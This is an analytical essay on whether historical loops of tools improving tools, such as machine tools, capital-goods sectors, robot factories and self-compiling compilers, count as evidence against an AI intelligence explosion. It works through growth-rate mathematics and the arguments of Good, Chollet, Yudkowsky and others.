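# Tools that build better tools as evidence against an intelligence explosion

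## The argument, and what would count as an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which the capability of machines grows faster and faster because better machines design still better ones. Some people expect one to begin once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Sceptics answer that people have used tools to make better tools for centuries without causing an explosion, and they see no reason why AI should be different. Lathes cut the parts of better lathes, computers help to design faster computers, and discoveries lead to instruments that lead to more discoveries. The usual reply is that people did part of the work in every one of those loops, and people do not think any faster when their tools improve, so a loop without people would not have that limit.

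The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he did not try to guess what principles they would devise.

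Good's argument plausibly shows that machines could design better machines, but not that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, which designs one that is 5 percent more capable, then 2.5 percent, and so on for ever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet capability never rises more than about 21 percent above where it began. Good needs a further premise about how much better each machine is and how soon it arrives. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

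### The argument from precedent

Where Good has a gap, the sceptics put history. Their argument runs:

1. Loops in which a technology helps to improve itself are old and common.
2. None of them has exploded.
3. AI that helps to build better AI is one more such loop.
4. So AI will probably not explode either.

This argument is inductive, so its strength depends on how closely past cases of tools building better tools resemble AI building better AI. Some of its defenders hold much stronger versions of it than others.

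Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, gave an early version of the argument in 2010. He argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist in the form of organizations, which combine the work of many people with software and huge stores of recorded knowledge. Many of them work at improving themselves. His favourite example is the chip maker Intel, whose computers help to design the next generation of computers. Yet the percentage growth of Intel and Google had slowed as they got bigger. Naam concluded that the ability to improve oneself does not "always lead to runaway growth", a conclusion Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. One counterexample is enough to establish that and to refute "unquestionably", but not to establish step 4. Naam made a stronger claim a few years later in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which calls the "hard takeoff",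 in which an AI redesigns itself over and over in ever shorter times, "almost certainly wrong".

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, took the most sweeping position in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a longtime proponent of the explosion idea, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and the rest of civilization. People keep adding to this external intelligence, and Chollet says this loop "has been in action for a long time" and that the arrival of better brains "will not qualitatively affect it". His other examples include manufacturing robots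 that make better manufacturing robots, empires whose size gives them the means to expand, and investors whose money makes more money.

Chollet also offers a reason why step 2 should be true. When one part of a system improves itself, he argues, the other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces arise. This matters because such a reason would also apply to AI, even if AI differed from robots and empires in many other ways. But he then claims much more than he needs to. He says that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" and that civilization's own progress has been roughly linear.

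The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in a book first published in 2016 and revised in 2024, starts from Naam's argument and extends it to the whole economy. He argues that the newest tools have always built the next ones in combination with all the older tools, and that human ingenuity is one component among many. He doubts that human programmers are the main limit on building better machines. Even if they were, and a million times as many agents began working on software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, and overcoming those limits would require advancing the whole economy. Whether intelligence can explode therefore depends on whether the economy can. Vinding does not rule that out. He grants that the growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, and bases his doubts about a repeat on recent trends in economic growth and hardware. His position is much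 more cautious than Chollet's, and it weakens step 2, because the largest loop, the world economy, has sped up before.

### When a loop runs away

Step 2 depends on what "exploded" means, and here a little mathematics saves a lot of argument. Take some measure of the level of a technology, and let its rate of improvement depend on that level:

rate of improvement = k × level^r

The philosopher Toby Ord describes this as a common approach in recent work on the subject (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The constant k sets the initial pace, and the returns exponent r determines how the pace changes as the level rises. When both are positive, the feedback is positive too, meaning that a better technology improves faster than a worse one. The table shows three such loops. Each starts at level 1 with k at 0.1 per year, so all three initially grow at 10 percent a year.

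| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | – |

With r at 0.5, the technology gains more each year than the year before, but its growth rate falls to 5 percent a year when the level reaches 4 and to 1 percent when it reaches 100. The first doubling takes about 8 years, the second 12 and the third 17. With r at 1, growth stays at 10 percent a year and each doubling takes about 7 years. With r at 1.5, the growth rate rises to 20 percent at level 4 and 100 percent at level 100. Successive doublings take 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1 years, and infinitely many of them fit into twenty years. The three columns differ so little after five years that, with ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell from such a short record which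 kind of loop they were looking at.

Economists call r an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Here the input is the level of the technology and the output is its rate of improvement, so if r is 0.5, a technology that is 1 percent better improves about 0.5 percent faster. Elasticities are also useful for analyzing loops made of several links. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength, and add the strengths of loops that run side by side. If 1 percent faster chips make design software 0.8 percent more useful, and 1 percent more useful software speeds up the improvement of chips by 0.5 percent, that loop has a strength of 0.4. Adding a second loop of strength 0.5 brings the total to 0.9, so growth still fades. Adding a third loop of only 0.2 brings the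 total to 1.1, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

Forecasting is hard because one weak link can therefore spoil a loop, while several weak loops can combine into a strong one. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal of Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial civilizations, a product of factors whose values nobody knows precisely enough.

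The most important words in the definition are "with the other inputs held fixed". A technology can double every few years for decades because more and more people and money go into it, even while r is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that economists have found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A steady exponential curve in the historical record is therefore not evidence of an exponent of 1, since growing outside inputs may be sustaining progress that would otherwise slow down. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, a growth rate that rises as the technology improves, with no increase in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. The historical elasticities alone do not settle what happens when the technology itself supplies the researchers.

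Naam's case against a hard takeoff amounts to a claim about r. He notes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because the computation required by even the fastest approximate methods grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing minds is similar, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor only about 40 percent more intelligent than itself (the square root of 2 is 1.41). That successor could manage a further 19 percent and the next one less, so all the gains after the first AI would add up to one doubling.

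Naam's sums are right, but he assumes without saying so that each AI starts from a blank sheet and has the same time to work in. Engineers normally start from the last design. If design work accumulates, the same squared difficulty gives growth in a straight line (r = 0) with no ceiling. That is still far from an explosion, so Naam's conclusion holds, but the process does not stop as he describes. More generally, if the total work needed to reach a level grows as that level to the power p, and each AI works at a speed proportional to its level, then r is 2 − p. The loop runs away only when p is below 1. This agrees with Naam's remark that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty scales linearly or very nearly so.

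Nobody has shown that designing minds resembles simulating molecules. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess as the analogy instead, and supposes that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Growth would then be barely faster than linear. The post calls such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design but grants that we cannot know for sure. This is enough to dispute the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but an analogy with one game is weak support for a forecast.

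Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as in the last column of the table. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he shows that it is harder to get than the equation suggests. Real feedback loops run in steps, because an AI has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each step adds. For example, suppose each step adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It never reaches infinity, but it clearly explodes. Sceptics and proponents have reason to argue about this wider sense of the word,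 in which the rate of growth keeps rising because better machines design better ones.

### "Precedented, therefore harmless"

Several of Chollet's critics disputed step 2. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but not with this step. He wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use it to make more progress. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, points to the curves of world population and output per person over the centuries. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that world output plainly refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially.

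The critics are right about that claim. But steady exponential growth belongs in the middle column of the table, and a sceptic can accept any amount of it and still hold that there has been no explosion. To refute step 2, a critic has to find a loop whose growth rate rose, and show that it rose because the technology fed back on itself and not merely because more people joined in.

Yudkowsky's more general reply does not dispute step 2. He agrees that the world is full of recursive self-improvement if the term means any process with at least one positive feedback loop. But a fission weapon is also such a process, since neutrons split nuclei, which release more neutrons. Feedback loops differ enormously in speed, so knowing that a process contains one tells us very little about how it will behave. He classifies Chollet's reasoning as "precedented, therefore harmless", one of the fallacies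 in a list called *harmless supernova*. In the list's example, someone argues that society should be able to manage a supernova because it has managed to regulate thermonuclear weapons, which already release "super" amounts of heat.

In a nuclear bomb, each generation of neutrons is larger than the last by roughly the same factor. The exponent is therefore 1 while the chain reaction lasts, so a nuclear explosion does not meet the definition of an explosion given above. It is devastating because each generation takes only around ten billionths of a second. In a power station, engineers hold the same kind of chain reaction steady for months. The exponent alone therefore does not determine the speed. A sceptic who proved that the exponent for AI is no higher than 1 would have ruled out a rising growth rate, but would not have shown that AI will improve slowly.

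This objection is to step 3, and in particular to the word "such". Yudkowsky accepts step 1 on the broad definition. But on that definition, an old loop and a new one need only have positive feedback in common, and positive feedback is compatible with every column of the table. The definitions in use make it easy to shift from one meaning to another. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the broad sense could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, and contrast it with a 2026 definition by Favaro and Clark, who reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Step 1 is true in the broad sense, but the old loops don't qualify in the narrow sense because people were still working in them.

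Yudkowsky's reply leaves much of the argument unanswered. He gives no reason to think that AI's loop will be fast, and he says plainly that he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. The bomb analogy also doesn't address the claim about bottlenecks, which he answers with a thought experiment. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers to work on, but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because they would spend the rest of the time waiting for results, but that this would still be a great deal faster. Someone who shares Vinding's view of hardware and energy would put the number far lower, and the bomb analogy can't settle the disagreement.

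Chollet's appeal to limits is weaker. Physical limits surely exist, but the same list of fallacies includes "bounded, therefore harmless", and a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. Ord likewise points out that accelerating growth that eventually levels off may pass through many orders of magnitude first, so a limit is reassuring only if there is reason to think it is close.

The sceptic's best course is to give up the broad class and defend a narrower one, limited to loops that resemble AI in that a technology improves the means of its own improvement. Machine tools, compilers and chips do this. A fission weapon does not, because its chain reaction multiplies neutrons without improving them or the bomb's design. The bomb is therefore a much weaker counterexample to an induction over the narrower class, but listing examples is not enough. For each loop, the sceptic has to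 say how much a better tool sped up the next improvement, how long each cycle took, and how much of the work people still did.

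## Machine tools that make machine tools

Machine tools are power-driven machines that cut, form or shape metal, such as lathes, drills and milling machines. They are literally "tools that make better tools", because older lathes make the parts for new ones. Carlsson (1984), in *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective*, dates their modern development from about 1775, when workshops still built nearly all machinery out of wood.

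The loop included other industries from the beginning. James Watt's steam engine needed a round cylinder, and Carlsson thinks the engine would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's new boring machine. Steam engines then gave ironmakers more power, cheap iron replaced wood in machinery, and iron machinery created demand for tools that could cut metal accurately.

### Accuracy from less accurate tools

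A lathe copies its own errors into the parts it cuts, so a new lathe built from those parts should be no better than the old one, and probably a little worse. Toolmakers solved this problem by finding procedures that produce results more accurate than the equipment used.

The simplest of these procedures makes a flat surface, which an engineering workshop needs as a reference for almost everything else. The English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth described it in a passage reprinted by Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. He spread colouring matter on one iron plate and laid a second plate on it. The colour rubbed off on the second plate's high spots, so he scraped those down and tried again until the two plates matched. But matching plates may both be curved, since a shallow dome fits into a shallow bowl. Whitworth therefore fitted a third plate to both of the others. If the first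 plate were a dome, the other two would both have to be bowls to fit it, and then they would not fit each other.

Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates above true flatness at some point. The first two fit when b = −a, the first and third when c = −a, and the last two when c = −b. Only a = b = c = 0 satisfies all three equations. A twisted plate can still pass this test if the plates always meet in the same orientation, so careful workers also give one of them a quarter turn. The method doesn't require a flat plate or an accurate machine to begin with. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, Whitworth was following Henry Maudslay, a London engineer of the previous generation. The Royal Society's *Hexagonal surface plate* mentions that one of the plates was shown publicly at a scientific meeting in Glasgow in 1840.

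Screws were harder. In a lathe that cuts screw threads, a long "lead screw" drags the cutting tool along the turning workpiece, so any error in the lead screw becomes an error in the product. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* (Battison, 1966) traces the idea to a drawing of 1483. Around 1800 Maudslay combined a lead screw with a sliding tool holder and a set of interchangeable gears, so that one good screw could produce screws of many pitches. One of his lathes had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch and 28 gear wheels with between 15 and 50 teeth. With a 15-tooth wheel driving a 50-tooth wheel, the lead screw makes 0.3 of a turn for each turn of the work, which moves the tool forward a hundredth of an inch and so cuts 100 threads to the inch.

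As Battison points out, Maudslay's lathe could transfer to the work only the accuracy its maker had built into it, so Maudslay had to make the first good screw without it. He pressed a hardened knife, set at a precise angle, against a revolving cylinder of soft metal or wood. The blade's angle made the cylinder creep forward as it turned, while a second tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best as lead screws.

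Maudslay could also average errors out. A long nut rests on many threads at once and so follows their average position. One of his finest screws had 50 threads to the inch and a nut 12 inches long, which gripped 600 threads. If the errors in the threads were independent, averaging them would reduce the error by a factor of about 24, the square root of 600. The real gain was surely smaller, because neighbouring threads tend to share errors. If all the threads are slightly too far apart, averaging won't remove the error, and the maker has to measure it and correct for it separately.

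Better screws and flatter plates made better measurement possible. Research Press reproduces a description of Whitworth's measuring machine, in which one full turn of a wheel moved a flat steel face by one four-thousandth of an inch. The wheel had 250 divisions, so turning it by one division moved the face a millionth of an inch. That small a movement determined whether a small metal piece held between two faces stayed up or fell.

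These procedures answer the puzzle about copied errors, but people invented them and did the comparing, selecting and scraping. Better tools helped with some of the work and left the rest as slow as before. In Maudslay's most famous job, for example, he and the engineer Marc Brunel worked from 1800 to 1808 on 44 machines that made pulley blocks for the Royal Navy. Ten unskilled men could then do the work of 110 skilled ones, but this elevenfold gain in making blocks did not allow anyone to design the next set of machines eleven times faster. The navy kept using the old set until wooden blocks were going out of use.

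### From guns to cars

Later improvements came mostly from solving customers' problems. Rosenberg's (1963) *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* is the classic account of how they spread. Its central idea is "technological convergence", meaning that products as different as guns, sewing machines and bicycles require many of the same metalworking operations, so a solution found for one industry is useful to the next. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, Bresnahan (2019) describes the result as collective learning that builds a pool of knowledge among the toolmakers.

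Rosenberg documents the chain. American gunmakers were forging parts in dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers took up the technique in 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope built his first Columbia bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding machines could finish the hardened balls accurately enough to make them identical in size. Lathes developed for bicycle hubs soon turned crankpins for locomotives. By 1905 many factories that had made only bicycles five years earlier were mainly making cars, and after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30 percent of all machine tools. Designers of machine tools also borrowed from the products. The machines that made the Colt revolver had parts arranged like the revolver's own, and designers later took mechanisms from cars.

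The gains could be large. When Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, his suppliers could not make components fast enough, and Carlsson reports that a new machine cut the time for making a flywheel from eighteen minutes to about one. The average power of machine tools rose from 11.9 horsepower in 1938 to 23.4 in 1948 and 50 in 1958, doubling every decade. But one part of the system often held back another. German and American firms adapted cemented carbide, a very hard cutting material, for machine tools in 1928, but it took American manufacturers until 1939 to build machines powerful and rigid enough to use it well. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, the cutters were instead the limit, breaking before the machines reached full power. Bottlenecks of this kind, which Chollet has in mind, slowed progress for years at a time, although engineers did get past them.

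*Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) counts American patents for metalworking lathes and compares them with employment in the machinery industry. Patents rose from fewer than one a year in 1836–46 to more than 90 around 1920, while the number of machinery workers rose from 13,000 to 773,000. From the late 1840s onwards, Thomson's figures work out at between 10 and 30 lathe patents a year for every 100,000 workers, with the peak around 1870 and the low point around 1910. The machinists of 1920 had far better tools than those of 1870 but took out fewer patents per head. Patents are a poor measure of how much a technology improves, and most machinists never invented anything, but the simplest reading is that invention grew because more people were doing it, rather than because better tools sped it up.

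Those people also spread the knowledge. Thomson followed 106 prominent workers at Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island company that developed tools for making sewing machines and then sold the tools. Almost 70 percent of them left, joining or founding 91 firms in all. They received 872 patents after joining Brown and Sharpe, but the company used only a fifth of them. People learned far more about designing the next milling machine from a few years in the workshop where the current one was designed than from the machine itself.

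A longer record comes from the Italian gunmaker Beretta. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) reports a study by Ramchandran Jaikumar, who divided two centuries of the company's history into six systems of production. The table shows each system's gain in productivity over the previous one and the share of all work that went into correcting faulty parts.

| System | First used | At Beretta | Productivity gain | Rework |
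|---|---|---|---|---|
| General machine tools | 1800 | 1810 | 4 times | 80% |
| Interchangeable parts | 1830 | 1860 | 3 times | 50% |
| Scientific management | 1900 | 1928 | 3 times | 25% |
| Statistical process control | 1930 | 1950 | 1.5 times | 8% |
| Numerical control | 1960 | 1976 | 3 times | 2% |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing | about 1985 | 1987 | 3 times | 0.5% |

Together the six gains multiply productivity almost 500 times. At Beretta they also came faster and faster. The first threefold gain took 50 years to arrive and the last took 11. Much of this acceleration came from Beretta catching up with other manufacturers, which weakens it as evidence that the loop itself was accelerating. Beretta adopted interchangeable parts 30 years after their first use elsewhere, and computer-integrated manufacturing about two years after. The intervals between the first uses of each system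 were 30, 70, 30, 30 and 25 years, which shows no clear trend. The last two systems also depended on computers, which the machine-tool industry did not invent.

People have used machine tools to make better machine tools for two centuries. The gains have been large, but there is no sign that the growth rate kept rising on its own. This is the evidence the sceptic needs for step 2 of the argument from precedent. It supports the conclusion about AI less strongly, because people did the inventing throughout.

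### The arithmetic of machines making machines

Machine tools can also make *more* machine tools, and the mathematics of this is simple. The Soviet economist Grigory Feldman worked it out in 1928, and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis arrived at much the same model independently in the early 1950s. They divided the economy into a sector that makes capital goods, such as machines and steel, and a sector that makes consumer goods. The capital-goods sector supplies both sectors with machines, including itself. Its growth is therefore:

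growth rate = share of output reinvested in the sector × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose the machine tool sector has machines worth 100 and produces new machines worth 30 each year. If it keeps 30 percent of the new machines for itself, it adds machines worth 9 and grows by 9 percent a year. If it keeps them all, it grows by 30 percent. When 5 percent of the sector's machines wear out every year, these rates fall to 4 and 25 percent.

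Consumers have to wait for the benefits of faster growth. At a share of 1, factories that make clothes or furniture get no new machines. Raising the share from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the growth rate to 18 percent before depreciation, but the consumer industries need more than ten years to receive as many machines in total as they would have had at 0.3.

Neither the share nor the ratio depends on how many machines there are, so the growth rate stays constant as the stock of machines grows, and the returns exponent r, applied to the number of machines, is exactly 1. After thirty years at 9 percent, the sector is thirteen times larger and still growing at 9 percent. The share can't go above 1, so the growth rate can keep rising only if output per unit of capital keeps rising, which means the machines have to get better. If a 1 percent larger stock of machines came with 0.1 percent more output per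 machine, r would be 1.1, and growth would rise from 9 to 11.3 percent by the time the stock had grown tenfold.

It can just as easily fall. Suppose the number of workers is fixed, and 1 percent more machines produce only 0.4 percent more output because there are fewer people to run each one. Then r is 0.4. After the stock of machines grows tenfold, output per unit of capital is down from 0.3 to about 0.075, and growth before depreciation is down from 9 to 2.3 percent a year.

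Something like this happened in the Soviet Union. Its planners soon dropped Feldman's equations, but from the first Five-Year Plan in 1928 they gave heavy industry the priority he had recommended. Industry grew very fast in the 1930s, as millions of peasants moved into factories, while living standards suffered terribly. Western estimates put the growth of the whole economy at five or six percent a year in the 1950s but only about two percent by the early 1980s. The country was still investing heavily, but each new machine added less than earlier ones had, because workers had become scarce and technology was improving slowly.

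India had plenty of workers when it tried the policy. Its second Five-Year Plan, which began in 1956, followed Mahalanobis's model and invested heavily in steel and machinery. Within two years the country was running out of foreign currency to pay for imported equipment, and in the mid-1960s it had serious food shortages. Heavy industry expanded, but national income grew by only about 3.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1980. Neither country is a clean test of the model, since collective farms, trade barriers and industrial licences also affected growth, but both ran short of things that capital goods alone could not supply.

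### Robots that build robots

If machines multiply slowly because workers are scarce, robots that build robots should multiply much faster. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has had robots building robots in one of its factories since 2001. They assemble about 50 new robots a day and can run for up to 30 days without supervision. If such a factory contained, say, 1,000 robots, they could build another 1,000 in 20 days. A population that doubled every 20 days would grow more than 300,000-fold in a year.

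Fanuc's robots build more robots, but this has not led to runaway growth. Fanuc sells its robots instead of setting them all to work on building more, so production depends on how many customers want. Assembly is also only the last step, and people still help mine the ore, cast the metal and make the chips. A month of unattended work produces more robots of the same design, and engineers have to design the next model.

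An empty factory floor is a poor guide to how far a loop has been automated. In Beretta's most automated system, people are normally absent from the production area, but Bohn gives the smallest workable plant as 30 machines and 30 people. Twenty of those people are staff and ten are line workers, compared with 100 staff and 200 line workers under statistical process control. The people who remain work at computers, where they run experiments, analyze data and improve the process. Automation had removed most of the people who made the guns, leaving a majority who improved how the guns were made.

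### An industrial explosion

Some researchers ask what would happen if AI and robots did all of this work, from mining to design. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a loop in which robots build chip factories and the chips run AI that designs better robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is 1 even if the robots never improve. If they also improve robot technology "at all", r is above 1 and growth accelerates. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought estimates about an 80 percent chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

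*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast such a loop could run. Binder took the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, replaced workers with robots and computer chips, and calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. If production methods stay as they were in 2017, physical output doubles roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference.

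The calculation resembles Feldman's, except that the economy can now make workers too. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. Binder argues that robots remove this obstacle, making it worthwhile to reinvest far more. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

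Binder's "industrial explosion" is exponential growth at a constant rate, so by itself it does not meet the definition of an explosion used here. Like the chain reaction in a bomb, it is dramatic because each doubling takes little time. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation about four, because there are few robots today and few machines to build them. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years.

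Some jobs may be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This argument is good if most people can learn the remaining task, but much less convincing if the task needs rare skills, as toolmaking did in Maudslay's time.

The acceleration would have to come from better robots. Forethought is right that any improvement puts r above 1 if everything else doubles exactly. But if the growth rate rises by only 1 percent for each doubling in the number of robots, it takes about 70 doublings for the growth rate itself to double, and the Earth would run out of material long before that. A small drag from scarce resources would also cancel so small a gain. Forethought replies, correctly, that innovation has historically more than made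 up for scarcer raw materials. But people did the innovating, so Forethought is assuming that AI will do it at least as well.

Another essay, *The industrial explosion*, estimates a much larger effect. It says the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, which corresponds to an r between 1.2 and 2. If the doubling time starts at one year, then in the slowest case, five doublings, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. After a hundred-thousandfold increase, which is about how far Forethought thinks chip production could expand using energy captured on Earth, the doubling time would be around five weeks, and the expansion would have taken about seven years. In the fastest case, the formula gives a doubling time of five minutes at the same point. Nobody can build a factory in five minutes, so the formula must stop applying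 well before then.

How short the doubling time could get is an open question. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week, as well as the limits set by natural resources. Chip factories currently take years to build, though Forethought expects AI to shorten that. One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that its shortest doubling times were too short for a factory that runs on solar power. Such a factory can grow only as fast as its panels generate the energy needed to make more panels and everything else in the factory. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so doubling every week would require panels that take far less energy to make, or another source of power.

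## Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can carry out. Good compilers also optimize programs, rearranging them to run faster while still giving the same results. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can translate and optimize its own code. This loop needs no ore, factories or customers, and each round takes minutes. Of the old examples of tools improving tools, it most resembles a machine improving itself, but the improvement stops almost at once.

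### How a compiler compiles itself

Something has to translate the first compiler. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin faced this problem at MIT in the early 1960s, when they wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp itself. Lisp, a language designed for research on artificial intelligence, already had an interpreter, a program that carries out code step by step without translating it first. Hart and Levin used the interpreter to run their compiler and had it translate its own code. This took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090, one of the most powerful computers of the time, but they only had to do it once.

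Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* quotes Hart and Levin's claim that no compiler had compiled itself this way before, though Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE may have a rival claim. Hart and Levin expected compiled code to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted code. Olsen thinks this was mostly because the interpreter was inefficient. At that ratio, the compiled compiler could have compiled itself again in about eight seconds instead of five minutes, but doing so would not have made it any faster.

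The more lasting benefit went to the programmers. Robert Brayton had written an earlier Lisp compiler in assembly language, which spells out the processor's instructions one by one. That compiler was apparently harder to maintain than the new one, according to McJones in *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)*.

### Why the third build is the same as the second

Suppose engineers write a new version of a compiler, and its better optimizer makes programs run 20 percent faster than the old version did. They build it in three steps:

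1. The old compiler translates the new source code. This produces build A, which optimizes in the new way but runs at the old speed, because the old optimizer worked on it.
2. Build A translates the same source code. This produces build B, which also optimizes in the new way and runs 20 percent faster.
3. Build B translates the same source code again, producing build C.

Builds A and B follow the same rules, so they turn the same source code into the same instructions. Build C is therefore identical to build B. If A takes 60 seconds to translate the compiler and B takes 50, then C and all later builds also take 50. If each build were instead 20 percent faster than the one before, the time would fall below ten seconds within ten more builds.

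Mathematicians call a result like build B a fixed point, because repeating the process leaves it unchanged. Compiler engineers rely on this property as a test. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, part of the manual for a widely used free compiler, describes this three-stage build as the default and provides a command to compare the last two stages. If the third stage differs from the second, the compiler has a bug, as OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* explains.

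The gains stop after one round because build B runs faster than build A but arranges programs in exactly the same way. They could compound only if optimizing the compiler also made it better at optimizing programs.

Profile-guided optimization can make the compiler a little faster still. Engineers run the compiler on typical programs, record which parts of its code run the most, and use that record to rebuild it. GCC's build system has an option for this, and users of Clang, another major compiler, report that it cuts compile times by about 20 percent. But repeating the process gains very little, because the record mostly reflects the compiler's source code and the test programs, and neither has changed.

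### A doubling every eighteen years

Compilers do get better at optimizing, because people rewrite them. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly as a joke, a law that compiler advances double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimization made a typical program about four times as fast, or two doublings, and that researchers had been working on it for about 36 years.

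In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) tested this by comparing standard benchmark programs with and without optimization on the same type of machine. Optimization made programs that work mainly with whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years from 1955 to 2000, these gains come to just under 3 percent a year for the first group and just under 5 percent for the second. Scott expected better hardware to deliver about 60 percent a year.

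These figures are rough. Even with optimization turned off, the compiler used some clever techniques, so the test missed part of the progress. The scientific figure may be too high, because Scott compared the manufacturer's best published results with unoptimized code from a different compiler.

A 2022 blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law*, found slower progress. Its author compiled a graphics library with versions of LLVM, the software behind Clang, from 2010 and 2020. The code produced by the newer version mostly ran 10 to 20 percent faster, which suggests that speed doubles about every 50 years. The author warned against reading much into the result, because the experiment took only an evening and the library was already carefully tuned by hand. Young compilers can improve much faster. One small test program in the Racket language sped up almost 16-fold in 17 years, but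 Racket had adopted another team's mature compiler during that time, so catching up probably explains much of the gain.

Machine learning has made little difference so far. Google engineers trained a model to decide when LLVM should copy a short function into the code that uses it, which made programs up to 7 percent smaller. This is useful, but the resulting compiler does not improve the training of the next model.

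In the LLVM test, the newer version also took more than twice as long to compile optimized code, because the extra analysis needed for better optimization took far more time than faster code could save.

A faster compiler could still speed itself up further by using the time it saves to search more thoroughly for optimizations. The LLVM figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. Compile time rose 2.2-fold and the code became about 15 percent faster. If the extra compile time accounted for the whole gain and the engineers' work for none of it, the elasticity of code speed with respect to compile time would be about 0.18. A compiler that ran 20 percent faster could then do 20 percent more searching and make its code another 3 percent faster, which would allow a further gain of 0.6 percent, and so on. The original 20 percent would grow to about 25 percent and stop. Less carefully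 tuned code might gain more from the extra searching, but the elasticity would have to be more than five times as high for the gains to keep compounding.

Compilers have probably improved programmer productivity more than program performance. *Yannis's Law* (2003) estimates that a small indexing program that took a good programmer a week or two in 1972 took an hour or two in 2003, a 40-fold gain, or a doubling every six years. This is one person's estimate for one small task, and compilers account for only part of the gain. But it points to a loop that does repeat, in which people use compilers to write better compilers in more convenient languages, as Hart and Levin did.

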